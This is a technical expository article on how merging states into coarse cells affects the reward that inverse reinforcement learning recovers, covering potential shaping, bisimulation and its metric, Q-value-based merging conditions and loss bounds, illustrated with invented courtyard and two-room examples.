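# How state abstraction and aggregation change the reward that inverse reinforcement learning recovers

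## Reward inference and merged states: the background

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The learner, usually a computer program, receives a record of what a person, animal or machine did and a description of the surroundings, and works out which rewards would make that behaviour sensible. The surroundings often contain far more distinct situations than the record has steps, so the learner groups situations together. For example, suppose the learner divides a courtyard into square cells, and a puddle fills a quarter of one cell. A walker steps round the puddle without leaving the cell, so the record shows only that she passed through. The learner must assign a single reward to the whole cell, even though she disliked only the quarter with the puddle.

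Control theorists and economists tried to infer objectives from behaviour before machine-learning researchers took up the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether observed optimal control reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from choices. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), stated the problem for machine learning and described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set is large even when the learner sees the behaviour in full detail, and merging states loses further information.

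### Decision problems and soft-optimal policies

The standard model of the demonstrator's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35 now.

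A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the discounted reward that someone who starts in s and follows the policy can expect to collect. The Q-function asks the same about someone who first takes action a and then follows the policy:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)],

where the expectation runs over the next state s′.

A perfectly optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q-value. This makes a poor model of a demonstrator, for two reasons. Real people slip, and the model gives a slip probability zero. Perfect choices also carry little information, since they show which action came out on top and leave open by how much. Most current methods therefore assume a soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading probability over several actions. With the weight of the bonus set to 1, the value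 function includes the bonus and the solution is

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over the actions a,

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one 73 per cent of the time and the worse one 27 per cent. The logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies is 1, exactly the gap between the Q-values, so the frequencies show how strongly the demonstrator prefers one action to the other. A larger entropy bonus makes the frequencies more equal, and as the bonus approaches zero the agent becomes a perfect optimiser again.

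Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward on the assumption that the demonstrator follows a soft-optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation and derive the procedure. The reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of states and actions such as the distance to a kerb. The learner computes the soft-optimal policy for an initial set of weights and compares the discounted feature totals that this policy would collect with the totals in the demonstrations. It then raises the weight of each feature that the policy collects too little of and lowers the weight of each feature that it collects too much of, repeating the process until the totals agree. For rewards of this form, the same procedure maximises the probability of the recorded actions under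 the model.

When transitions are random, the entropy bonus has to be causal entropy, which adds up the randomness of the agent's own choices given the state at the time. The entropy of whole trajectories also counts the environment's randomness, and Gleave and Toyer show that maximising it biases the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

If each cell has its own feature, equal to 1 when the demonstrator is in that cell and 0 otherwise, the feature totals are discounted counts of visits to each cell. The demonstrations affect the fitted reward only through these counts, so the demonstrator's position within a cell makes no difference to the weights.

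### The reward identity and potential shaping

Taking the logarithm of the soft-optimal policy and substituting the definition of Q gives an equation for the reward:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

With enough data, the learner can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities by counting, but it cannot estimate V this way. Cao and colleagues proved that if the observed policy gives every action positive probability, then for any function V on the states, exactly one reward satisfies the identity. Under that reward, that policy is soft-optimal and V is its value function.

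The proof substitutes the constructed reward into the equation for the soft value function. Let g be the resulting value function minus the V that the learner picked. At the state where g is smallest, the equation implies that g is at least γ times an average of its values, and therefore at least γ times its minimum. Since γ is below 1, the minimum cannot be negative. The same reasoning at the state where g is largest shows that the maximum cannot be positive, so g is zero everywhere.

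Counting parameters gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The policy has only n(k−1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state, and these are the values of V.

Suppose two rewards fit the same behaviour, one built from V₁ and the other from V₂, and let D = V₂ − V₁. Subtracting one identity from the other shows that the rewards differ by D(s) − γE[D(s′)], a change called potential shaping. When these differences are discounted and summed along any route, the D terms for every state after the first cancel. Only D at the starting state remains, and it is the same for every route from there, so the agent's choices don't change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that,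 for rewards of the form r(s,a), a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to potential shaping but no further.

An invented example shows how different two such rewards can look. A person in a house with two rooms, A and B, tosses a coin each minute to decide whether to stay or change rooms, and γ is 0.9. If the learner sets V to 0 in both rooms, the identity gives every action a reward of log ½, or −0.69, which describes a person with no preference between the rooms. If the learner sets V to 10 in room A and 0 in room B, the identity gives the following rewards.

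| Action | Reward with V(A) = 0, V(B) = 0 | Reward with V(A) = 10, V(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Leave A for B | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| Stay in B | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Leave B for A | −0.69 | −9.69 |

Both columns produce the same coin tosses, even though the right-hand one seems to describe someone with strong feelings about room A. With the right-hand rewards, a person in B who enters A and leaves again collects −9.69 + 0.9 × 9.31, or −1.31, the same as one who stays in B for those two minutes.

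The two rewards stop agreeing when the house changes. If the door out of A jams, so that attempts to leave fail, the person keeps tossing her coin under the left-hand reward. Under the right-hand one, each push at the jammed door still has a reward of 9.31, compared with 0.31 for sitting still, and she pushes more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The learner included the door's old behaviour in the reward for pushing it, and it could not have detected the problem from the demonstrations because no push ever failed in them. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) makes the general point that a shaped reward defined on states and actions can lose its equivalence to the true one as soon as the transitions differ.

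Extra data or an extra assumption can narrow the choice. Cao and colleagues showed that the behavior of two demonstrators who share a reward but face different transitions or discount factors determines that reward up to a constant, provided that the two environments differ enough for the resulting equations to have a single solution. Fu and colleagues instead restrict the reward to depend on the state alone. In the two-room house, staying in A and leaving A must then have the same reward, so V(A) = V(B), and only the indifferent reward remains, up to a constant. This restriction works in general under a condition on the transitions, and only if the demonstrator's own reward depends only on the state. A third response is to accept the ambiguity and estimate one agreed representative. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample error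 guarantees for a representative defined by least squares.

The ambiguity also arises beyond small tables of states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the potential-shaping result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. The ambiguity is not specific to entropy either. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the condition for identifying the reward stays the same when another smooth, strongly convex function of the policy replaces the entropy term, although the recovered reward changes. A demonstrator who always takes the single best action gives the learner less information, because her choices do not show how much worse the other actions were.

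### Merging states

A state abstraction φ is a function that sends each state of the original problem, here called a fine state, to a coarse state, or cell. In the courtyard, φ turns exact positions into grid squares. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, describes how to build a decision problem on the cells from φ and a set of weights that add up to 1 within each cell.

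Someone working from behaviour would naturally choose the visit weights, w(s|c), the share of visits to cell c that fall on the fine state s. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, found support for such weights in a related problem, planning with a value function approximated by one constant per cell. He bounded the resulting loss and found benefits in weighting states by how often a suitable policy visits them in the long run.

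The coarse model is the decision problem with averaged rewards and transitions:

r̄(c,a) = Σ w(s|c) r(s,a), summed over the fine states s in c,

T̄(c′|c,a) = Σ w(s|c) T(s′|s,a), summed over s in c and s′ in c′.

Averaging within a cell can preserve the expected time and reward of a crossing but change the distribution of crossing times. Suppose, in another invented example, that a cell covers two successive stretches of path, gravel and then mud. Each takes one step to cross, with a reward of −1 for the gravel and −3 for the mud. A walker who always enters at the gravel end spends half her visits on each stretch, so the coarse model gives the cell a reward of −2 per step and a probability of ½ of leaving at each step. The expected crossing then takes two steps and has a total reward of −4 before discounting, which is correct. But the real walker always takes exactly two steps, whereas in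 the coarse model half the crossings take one step and a quarter take three or more. Her real chance of leaving depends on which stretch she is on, and therefore on how long she has been in the cell. The cells therefore lack the Markov property, which the coarse model assumes. Abel makes the same observation about a hallway with a merged row, noting that no Markov model on the merged states tracks every trajectory of the original, though some such models still support good policies.

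The averages also depend on who is walking. Suppose a second walker enters from the side half the time, directly onto the mud. One third of her visits are now to gravel and two thirds to mud, so the cell's reward becomes −2.33 and the chance of leaving rises to ⅔, even though the terrain and the rewards for gravel and mud are the same as before. The averages stop depending on these visit weights only when the fine states in a cell all have the same value for whatever the learner is averaging, as they do under bisimulation, a strict standard for merging.

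A learner that estimates the coarse model from logs, by counting recorded moves out of a cell after a given action, weights each fine state by how often the demonstrator took that action there. If she turns left only on the mud, the counts for "left" come only from the mud, and the resulting estimates differ from the averages above.

Going back from cells to fine states also requires a convention. Lifting gives each fine state the reward of its cell, so the lifted reward at s is r̄(φ(s),a). Abel treats policies the same way, taking the action that the coarse policy prescribes for the current fine state's cell. Lifting restores the original number of states but not the differences between states in the same cell, so gravel and mud would both get a reward of −2.

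### Where the merging enters

Merging can enter reward inference in two places, and published work does not always make clear which one is used. In one, the learner holds the reward constant on each cell but still plans on fine states. Abbeel and Ng (2004) ran an experiment of this type in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their grid had 128 by 128 squares, and each attempted move had a 30 per cent chance of failing and becoming a random one. They divided the grid into 64 "macrocells" of 16 by 16 squares and gave the reward one feature per macrocell. The learner therefore had to find 64 numbers, but it computed policies over all 16,384 squares. The simulated expert's reward was constant on every macrocell, so the merging lost nothing. When the true reward varies within a cell, Abbeel and Ng state that the learned policy falls short of the expert by at most an amount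 proportional to the largest leftover error in the reward. For the courtyard, that error is the difference between the puddle's reward and the single value given to its cell.

In the other arrangement, the learner also plans on the cells. It turns the record into a sequence of cells and actions, builds or estimates a coarse model, and looks for a reward that makes the observed action frequencies in each cell soft-optimal in that model. Some of Abbeel and Ng's comparison methods were similar, using policies with the same action probabilities throughout each macrocell, but they did not infer a reward.

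When planning uses fine states, the data still contain the walker's exact path, including her sidestep. A reward that is constant on the cell gives her no reason to sidestep, so comparing the predicted paths with the recorded ones can reveal the misfit. When planning uses cells, the data no longer show the sidestep by the time inference starts.

The reward identity makes the second situation worse than it appears. The theorem of Cao and colleagues requires only a finite decision process and a policy that gives every action positive probability. A coarse model with observed action frequencies meets these conditions, however badly the learner chose the cells, provided that the demonstrator tried every action in every cell. So for each choice of V on the cells, there is a reward on cells and actions that reproduces the coarse behaviour exactly. A perfect fit with such a reward is therefore no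 evidence that the merging was sound. A reward that depends only on the cell is easier to rule out, because its n values must account for n(k−1) independent action probabilities and often cannot.

The averaged reward r̄ generally differs from the reward that inference returns. Computing r̄ requires the fine reward, which is unknown. Inference estimates the coarse reward from behaviour, using a coarse model that may describe the transitions wrongly.

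### What a coarse reward has to do

People use different standards to judge whether an inferred reward is meaningful. The least demanding is that the reward reproduces the behaviour, and Abbeel and Ng require no more than this. They say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, and they guarantee only that the resulting policy performs about as well as the expert under that unknown reward. Potential shaping does no harm by this standard, and either column of the two-room table would meet it.

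Someone who wants to know what the demonstrator cares about needs more. Fu and colleagues give inferring an agent's intentions as one reason to prefer inverse reinforcement learning to plain imitation, and the right-hand column is misleading for that purpose. Merging states also makes the reward harder to interpret. Even if the learner somehow gave the puddle's cell a negative reward, a reader would think the walker disliked that patch of courtyard, when the walker was happy to cross the patch and objected to the water.

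A reward may also have to produce good behaviour on finer states after lifting, or under different dynamics. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when the policy they live under changes. A reward that merely matches current decisions gives no basis for predicting decisions after such a change, so a forecaster needs the rewards that people actually face. Good behaviour in a new setting does not always require a correct account of what the demonstrator cares about, however. If the low corner of the courtyard were filled in, the puddle would no longer matter, and a reward that omits it would then predict the walker's path correctly.

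Skalse and colleagues make such requirements precise by grouping rewards in two ways. The first puts together rewards that are indistinguishable from a given source of data, and the second puts together rewards that are interchangeable for a given use. The data suffice for the use when every group of the first kind lies inside a group of the second kind. Soft-optimal behaviour in one environment suffices for computing a policy in that environment, but may not suffice for another. They also prove that anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself. A record of cells is computed from a record of fine states by applying φ, so merging states can enlarge the groups of indistinguishable rewards but can never split them. For example, two walkers who avoid puddles in opposite corners of the same cell can leave identical cell records, and collecting more of these records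 will not distinguish them.

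## Deciding what the merged states must preserve

Merging states discards differences between them. How much this matters depends on whether those differences affect the rewards, the transitions, the values of actions, or only which action is best. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier researchers' merging rules into five types, from strictest to most permissive. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) presents the same five types with the main theorems about them. All five types assume a known reward, but reward inference starts without one.

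### Five conditions for merging

Bisimulation, which Li and colleagues call model-irrelevance, is the strictest. For every action, all fine states in a cell must have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each cell. Two matching staircases can share a cell even if they lead to different landings, as long as the landings also share a cell. The coarse reward is then the true reward of every fine state in the cell.

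A looser condition requires each action to have the same Q-value in all the fine states of a cell, under every policy that acts the same way throughout each cell. Without this restriction on policies, some bisimilar states would fail the condition. For example, two identical rooms with no way out have different Q-values under a policy that acts well in one and badly in the other.

States can have equal Q-values but different rewards. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and every action in state x earns 0.9 and ends the walk. Every action in state y earns nothing and leads to state z, where every action earns 1 and ends the walk. All Q-values in x and y are then 0.9, whatever the policy. If x and y are visited equally often, the cell that merges them has a reward of 0.45 and a ½ chance of leading to z. If y gets three quarters of the visits, the reward falls to 0.225 and the chance of reaching z rises to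 ¾. The cell's Q-value is 0.9 in both cases, so a planner loses nothing, but the walker never receives a reward of 0.45 or 0.225 in any state.

Merging states by optimal Q-values requires their Q-values to be equal only under the optimal policy. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) uses this condition to justify an abstraction for a robot that handles pegs and disks, a problem on which the system ran out of memory without abstraction. Rewards inside a cell can again differ, as long as differences in the value of the best continuation offset them.

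The next condition requires only that the fine states share a best action and that this action has the same value in each of them. The other actions may be slightly worse in one state and much worse in another.

The most permissive condition, policy-preserving aggregation, allows merging any states that share a best action, even if their values differ. Jong and Stone introduced it as "policy irrelevance" and pointed out that comparing one-step models, as bisimulation does, requires the true model of the environment.

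Walsh and colleagues give a grid world in which the three most permissive conditions lead to different state descriptions. A state consists of a column X, a row Y, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that grows with the current colour, and another changes the counter, with a fixed penalty. Neither action is worth taking, but merging by optimal Q-values must still keep the colour along with X and Y, because the colour affects the penalty for changing it. Merging by the best action and its value keeps only X and Y, and merging by the best action alone keeps only X.

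### When the coarse policy is optimal on fine states

According to Walsh and colleagues, the coarse model's optimal policy is also optimal on fine states under every condition except merging by best action alone. A short calculation shows why. Write V* and Q* for the optimal values on fine states, and suppose that all fine states in a cell share the same V*. If each cell receives this shared value, the coarse model values action a in cell c at

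Σ w(s|c) [r(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)]] = Σ w(s|c) Q*(s,a),

which is an average of the fine Q-values. If these are equal, so is their average. If the states share only a best action and its value, the average for that action is the shared value, and no other action can average more because none exceeds it in any fine state. In both cases the cell values satisfy the coarse model's own optimality equation, which has only one solution.

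States that share a best action but have different values break this argument. Suppose that a walker at a gate can take an uphill path to a full fruit stall or a flat path to a nearly empty one. The uphill path costs 1 and the flat path costs nothing. At either stall the best action is to take the fruit, which earns 10 at the full stall and 1 at the nearly empty one, and then the walk ends. Since the stalls share a best action, policy-preserving aggregation can merge them. With γ = 0.9, the paths have these values:

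| Path | Fine states | Coarse model, equal visits to the stalls | Coarse model, all visits to the full stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphill | 8 | 3.95 | 8 |
| Flat | 0.9 | 4.95 | 9 |

Both paths lead into the same cell in the coarse model, so the flat path is ahead by exactly 1 for any choice of weights. A walker who follows the coarse policy collects 0.9 when she could have collected 8. An optimal demonstrator visits only the full stall, and weighting by her visits (the last column) leads to the same mistake.

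Policy-preserving aggregation can also give misleading rewards inside a merged cell if the learner estimates them separately for each action. Suppose that two fine states have equal visits and the walk ends after one choice. In the first state, action a earns 10 and action b earns 9.9. In the second, a earns 1 and b earns −5. A soft-optimal demonstrator takes b 48 per cent of the time in the first state and 0.2 per cent of the time in the second, so nearly all the recorded uses of b come from the first. The logged rewards therefore average 9.82 for b and 4.10 for a, although a is better in both states. This reversal could not happen if a had the same value in both states.

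Similar limits apply to learners that never build a coarse model. Q-learning keeps a Q-value for each cell and action and updates it after every step. Walsh and colleagues report that it converges to a policy that is optimal on fine states when states are merged by bisimulation, by equal Q-values under every policy, or by equal optimal Q-values. If merged states share only the best action and its value, the Q-values may not converge unless the learner gathers its data with a fixed policy, but the highest-valued actions are still optimal. If merged states share only the best action, Q-learning can converge to a suboptimal policy.

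These results concern perfect optimisers. For a soft-optimal policy, the averaging argument still works if the fine states share all their soft Q-values, because V = log Σ exp Q is then the same in each. It can fail if they share only the best action and its value. Suppose two states are visited equally often and the walk ends after one choice. The best action is worth 2 in both states, and the alternative is worth 1 in one and −3 in the other. The demonstrator takes the best action 73 per cent of the time in the first state and 99 per cent in the second, or 86 per cent overall. The coarse model gives the alternative its average value, −1, and predicts that the demonstrator takes the best action 95 per cent of the time. A merge must therefore preserve more for a learner that infers rewards from choice frequencies than for a planner.

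### Why exact bisimulation merges almost nothing in a continuous system

Suppose a walker takes steps of exactly 10 centimetres along a dry corridor one metre long, with wet floor beyond its end. All dry positions have the same reward, but they can't share one cell, because the next step lands on the wet floor from the last 10 centimetres and from nowhere else in the corridor. The last 10 centimetres therefore need their own cell. The 10 centimetres before that lead into the new cell, so they need one too, and the splitting continues until the corridor is divided into ten cells.

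If the step length also varies at random, say with a normal distribution, the chance of reaching the wet floor changes continuously with position. No two positions have the same chance, so bisimulation cannot merge any of them.

Smoothly varying rewards have the same effect. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) gives an example whose states are the points s between 0 and 1. One action earns 1 − s and moves to a random point, and the other earns s and stays put. If the interval is cut into cells, all points in a cell have identical transition probabilities to the cells, so the transitions are lumpable. But the rewards differ between any two points, so no two are bisimilar.

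Exact equality is also fragile in finite problems. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup point out in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2004) that transition probabilities usually come from experiments or rough estimates. A tiny change in one estimate can separate states that were bisimilar before.

Looser conditions do not always help. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated a random problem with 100 states in which no two states had identical optimal Q-values, so no states could be merged even under this looser condition. Exact merging works well in problems with symmetry. In another of their problems, a grid 10 squares high and 4 wide, only moves that end in the top row earn a reward. All squares in a row have the same optimal Q-values, so the 40 states reduce to 10 without loss.

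### The bisimulation metric

Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance d(s,t) that is zero exactly when s and t are bisimilar. In their paper on infinite state spaces, the distance satisfies

d(s,t) = max over a of { |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γK(s,t,a) },

with the discount factor γ as the weight on future differences. The term K(s,t,a) is the Kantorovich distance between the next-state probabilities after taking a in s and after taking a in t. It treats each set of probabilities as a pile of sand, charges d(u,v) for moving one unit of sand from u to v, and takes the cheapest way of turning one pile into the other.

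Since d appears on both sides, this is a fixed-point equation. One way to solve it is to start with all distances at zero and repeatedly replace them with the values computed from the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a single solution.

In an invented example, a walker stands at one of two spots in a courtyard, s or t. In one step she moves to a sunny bench or a shady one, where she stays forever. The reward per step is 1 on the sunny bench and 0 on the shady one. She reaches the sunny bench with probability 0.6 from s and 0.5 from t. The reward for standing at s is 0, and for standing at t it is 0.05. There is only one action, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

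The distance D between the benches satisfies D = 1 + 0.9D, so D = 10. To turn the probabilities from s into those from t, one moves 0.1 of probability from the sunny bench to the shady one, at a cost of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Hence

d(s,t) = 0.05 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95.

This distance starts at zero, and the first three passes raise it to 0.05, 0.14 and 0.221. The first pass counts only the immediate difference in reward, and later passes add differences further ahead.

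Ferns and colleagues prove that optimal values never differ by more than the distance:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s,t).

In the example, V*(s) = 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4 and V*(t) = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.55. They differ by 0.85, less than 0.95, because the higher immediate reward at t partly offsets its lower expected future reward. The metric adds the two differences, so it does not reflect this offset.

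The finite-state paper also bounds the error of a coarse model that averages over the fine states of each cell with equal weights. A cell's value differs from the value of a fine state s inside it by at most

g(s) + γ/(1 − γ) × the largest g in the problem,

where g(s) is the average distance from s to the states in its own cell, counting s itself. Suppose that s and t share a cell and each bench keeps its own. Then g is 0.475 at both spots, and the bound is 0.475 + 9 × 0.475 = 4.75. The merged cell's actual value is 4.975, which is only 0.425 away from each true value. The bound is eleven times too large here because it allows for a fresh error at every future step, whereas the walker passes through this cell just once.

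On the interval from 0 to 1, the distance is |x − y|/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, dividing the interval into 100 equal cells therefore guarantees that optimal values vary by no more than 0.1 within a cell. With γ = 0.99, the same guarantee requires 1,000 cells.

The metric changes gradually when the model contains errors. For γ = 0.9 and rewards spanning a range of 1, a formula from Ferns and colleagues limits the change in any distance to 20 times the largest reward error plus 180 times the largest error in the transition probabilities. These multipliers are large, but small errors don't make states switch from identical to unrelated, as they can under exact bisimulation.

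The time needed to compute the Kantorovich metric grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states. Ferns and colleagues compared it with a simpler metric based on total variation, which measures how differently two sets of transitions distribute probability across bisimulation classes but ignores how similar the classes are. On a 5-by-5 grid, the simpler metric ran between 100 and 10,000 times faster. With a high discount factor, however, it went abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them as the tolerance rose, while the Kantorovich metric allowed models of intermediate size. Ferns and colleagues were not satisfied with any method they had tried for computing the metric on continuous states. A later paper, *Bisimulation Metrics for Continuous Markov Decision Processes*, offers what it describes as the first scheme for estimating such distances.

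Because the metric takes a maximum over actions, it can also assign a large distance to two states that differ only in the result of a bad action. Two positions on a wall, for example, can be far apart under the metric just because a fall would hurt more from one of them, even though no sensible person would jump from either. *Metrics and Continuity in Reinforcement Learning* lists later variants, including π-bisimulation metrics, which compare states under one given policy.

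### Approximate merging and its cost in value

Ferns and colleagues bound the error in values. Abel and colleagues bound how much reward the coarse policy loses on fine states, which anyone who plans to act on that policy needs to know. They relax the merging conditions from equality to a difference of at most ε, and scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

Their main result covers merging states with similar optimal Q-values. If these values differ by at most ε within each cell, every coarse Q-value is within ε/(1 − γ) of the corresponding fine one. The action that looks best in the coarse model is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the true best, because the coarse model may overrate the chosen action and underrate the best one. The walker can make this mistake at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

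The other merging conditions in the paper reduce to this one. Similar rewards and transition probabilities imply similar Q-values, but the tolerance on the Q-values has to grow with the number of fine states n, because differences of ε in the probability of reaching each cell can add up over many cells. Boltzmann merging compares action probabilities proportional to exp Q*, the same form as a soft-optimal policy. Adding 5 to every Q-value in a state leaves these probabilities unchanged, so similar probabilities do not guarantee similar Q-values. Abel and colleagues therefore also assume that the states' sums of exp Q* differ by at most κε, for some constant κ. Multinomial merging divides each Q-value by the sum of the Q-values in its state and needs a similar assumption.

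The right-hand column below gives the bounds for ε = 0.001, γ = 0.95, n = 100 and k = 3 actions, with κ at its most favourable value of 0. No policy can collect a total discounted reward of more than 1/(1 − γ) = 20.

| What is similar within a cell | Bound on the loss | Bound in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Q-values | 2ε/(1 − γ)² | 0.8 |
| Rewards and transitions to cells | 2ε(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)³ | 1,521 |
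| Boltzmann probabilities | 2ε(k/(1 − γ) + εκ + κ)/(1 − γ)² | 48 |
| Multinomial shares | 2ε(k/(1 − γ) + κ)/(1 − γ)² | 48 |

Only the bound for optimal Q-values is informative here, because the others exceed the largest possible loss. A further weakness of the Boltzmann bound is that its proof replaces exp(x) with 1 + x, which is accurate only near zero, while Q-values in this example can reach 20.

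Even the bound for optimal Q-values is pessimistic in practice. Abel and colleagues tested merging by optimal Q-values in five simulated problems with γ = 0.95, solving each problem first and then merging states greedily. In a taxi problem, where a driver must collect and deliver passengers, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss of value, although the bound at 0.02 allows a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. Above 0.025 the value fell sharply. Abel and colleagues explain that the driver earns nothing once merging removes information needed to reach the goal. In the random problem, which has many nearly optimal policies, the value fell gradually as the tolerance rose.

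The loss bound can also be combined with the bisimulation metric. If any two states in a cell are within distance δ, their optimal Q-values for each action differ by at most δ, by the same reasoning that limits the difference in V*. The coarse policy then loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ)².

The table summarises what each kind of merge guarantees to someone who knows the reward. The bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1, and the value bound for the bisimulation metric also assumes that the states within each cell have equal weights.

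| Condition within a cell | Rewards | Values | Coarse optimal policy on fine states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | Identical for each action | Exact Q-values for every policy that acts alike within cells | Optimal |
| Equal Q-values under every policy | Can differ if later rewards compensate | Exact Q-values for every policy that acts alike within cells | Optimal |
| Equal optimal Q-values | Can differ if the best continuation compensates | Exact optimal Q-values | Optimal |
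| Same best action, with the same value | Can differ, especially for other actions | Exact V*; Q-values of other actions averaged | Optimal |
| Same best action only | Can differ without limit | No guarantee | Can be suboptimal |
| Bisimulation distance at most δ | Differ by at most δ for each action | Coarse V* within δ/(1 − γ) | Loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ)² |
| Optimal Q-values within ε | Can differ by more than ε | Coarse Q-values within ε/(1 − γ) | Loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² |
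| Rewards and transitions to cells within ε | Differ by at most ε for each action | Coarse Q-values within ε(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)² | Loses at most 2ε(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)³ |

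## Choosing an abstraction before the reward is known

Bisimulation and the merging tests based on Q-values require the reward. A planner knows the reward and can run these tests before merging states. A learner that infers rewards must choose which states to merge first, and the reward it recovers depends on that choice. Bisimulation still requires the reward when it considers only the demonstrator's policy. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) introduces on-policy bisimulation, which ignores actions that a given policy never takes but still compares the rewards that the policy collects.

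The learner could instead infer a reward on fine states and use it to decide which states to merge, but rewards that differ only by potential shaping can fit the same behavior and imply different merges. In the two-room house, for example, the rooms are bisimilar under the indifferent reward, so they can share a cell, but they are not bisimilar under the shaped reward. The coin tosses fit both rewards, so the learner cannot tell from them whether to merge the rooms.

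### Merging by dynamics and symmetry

Checking whether transitions are lumpable requires no reward. If they are, and the unknown reward takes a single value ρ(c,a) for each cell and action, then the merge is a bisimulation. To see what this means for inference, try a value function v that is constant on cells. The Q-value of action a is then

ρ(c,a) + γ Σ T̄(c′|c,a) v(c′), summed over the cells c′,

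which is the same for every fine state in c. The soft value equation has only one solution, so the true values are constant on cells too, and a soft-optimal demonstrator acts identically throughout each cell. The visit weights drop out, and the coarse record determines the reward up to shaping by a function of the cell. This holds for every reward that is constant on the cells.

However, the dynamics alone do not determine which cells the learner should use. A single cell covering the whole courtyard is lumpable, because every action leaves the walker inside it. Deleting the reward term from the bisimulation metric also allows all states to be merged, because a distance of zero between every pair of states then solves the metric's equation. The learner must therefore decide in advance which features the reward might depend on, such as shade, water or distance from the kerb. It can start with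 cells in which these features are constant and split them until the partition is lumpable.

Candidate features also allow approximate merging. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the rewards of two states differ by no more than the largest difference in any feature. For example, if two states differ by 0.02 in one feature and 0.05 in the other, their rewards differ by at most 0.05. Replacing the reward difference in the bisimulation metric with this largest feature difference gives a distance at least as large as the true one for every reward of this form, so the earlier error bounds still apply. But the learner then also separates states that differ only in features the demonstrator ignores.

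If nobody has supplied features, the learner can generate candidates. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with polynomials of the state variables and choose among them by how strongly each feature's expected total correlates with trajectory probability. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) builds a small set of nonlinear features using only states from expert trajectories. Both methods choose inputs for a reward function, so the learner would still have to turn the features into cells and check the transitions.

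Symmetry can justify larger merges if the learner also relabels actions. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the example of walking, where moving the free leg forward means moving the right leg when the left is planted, and vice versa. He compared exact merges in three small simulated problems with known rewards. Bisimulation merged no states in any of the three. Exact merging with relabelled actions reduced the number of state-action pairs to 95 per cent of the original in a four-room grid, 33 per cent in a taxi problem and 20 per cent in a problem with a key and a door.

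A merge based on dynamics or symmetry fails if the reward depends on something the cells leave out. Suppose a path forks into two arms of equal length, with shade on the left and sun on the right. Walking through the shaded arm earns 2, walking through the sunny one earns nothing, and then the walk ends. With γ = 0.9, a soft-optimal walker turns left 86 per cent of the time. The arms have identical dynamics, so the learner merges them, and both turns now lead to the same cell. With a reward that depends only on the cell, the learner predicts an even split, but if the reward can also depend on the action, it can match the walker's choices exactly by giving a left turn 1.8 more than a right turn.

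The second reward assigns to left turns the value that the walker places on shade. If the shade moves to the right arm, the walker will follow it, but the inferred reward still predicts that she will turn left 86 per cent of the time. If the learner also treats left and right turns as mirror images, it cannot recover the preference at all, because its data then show only that she entered an arm.

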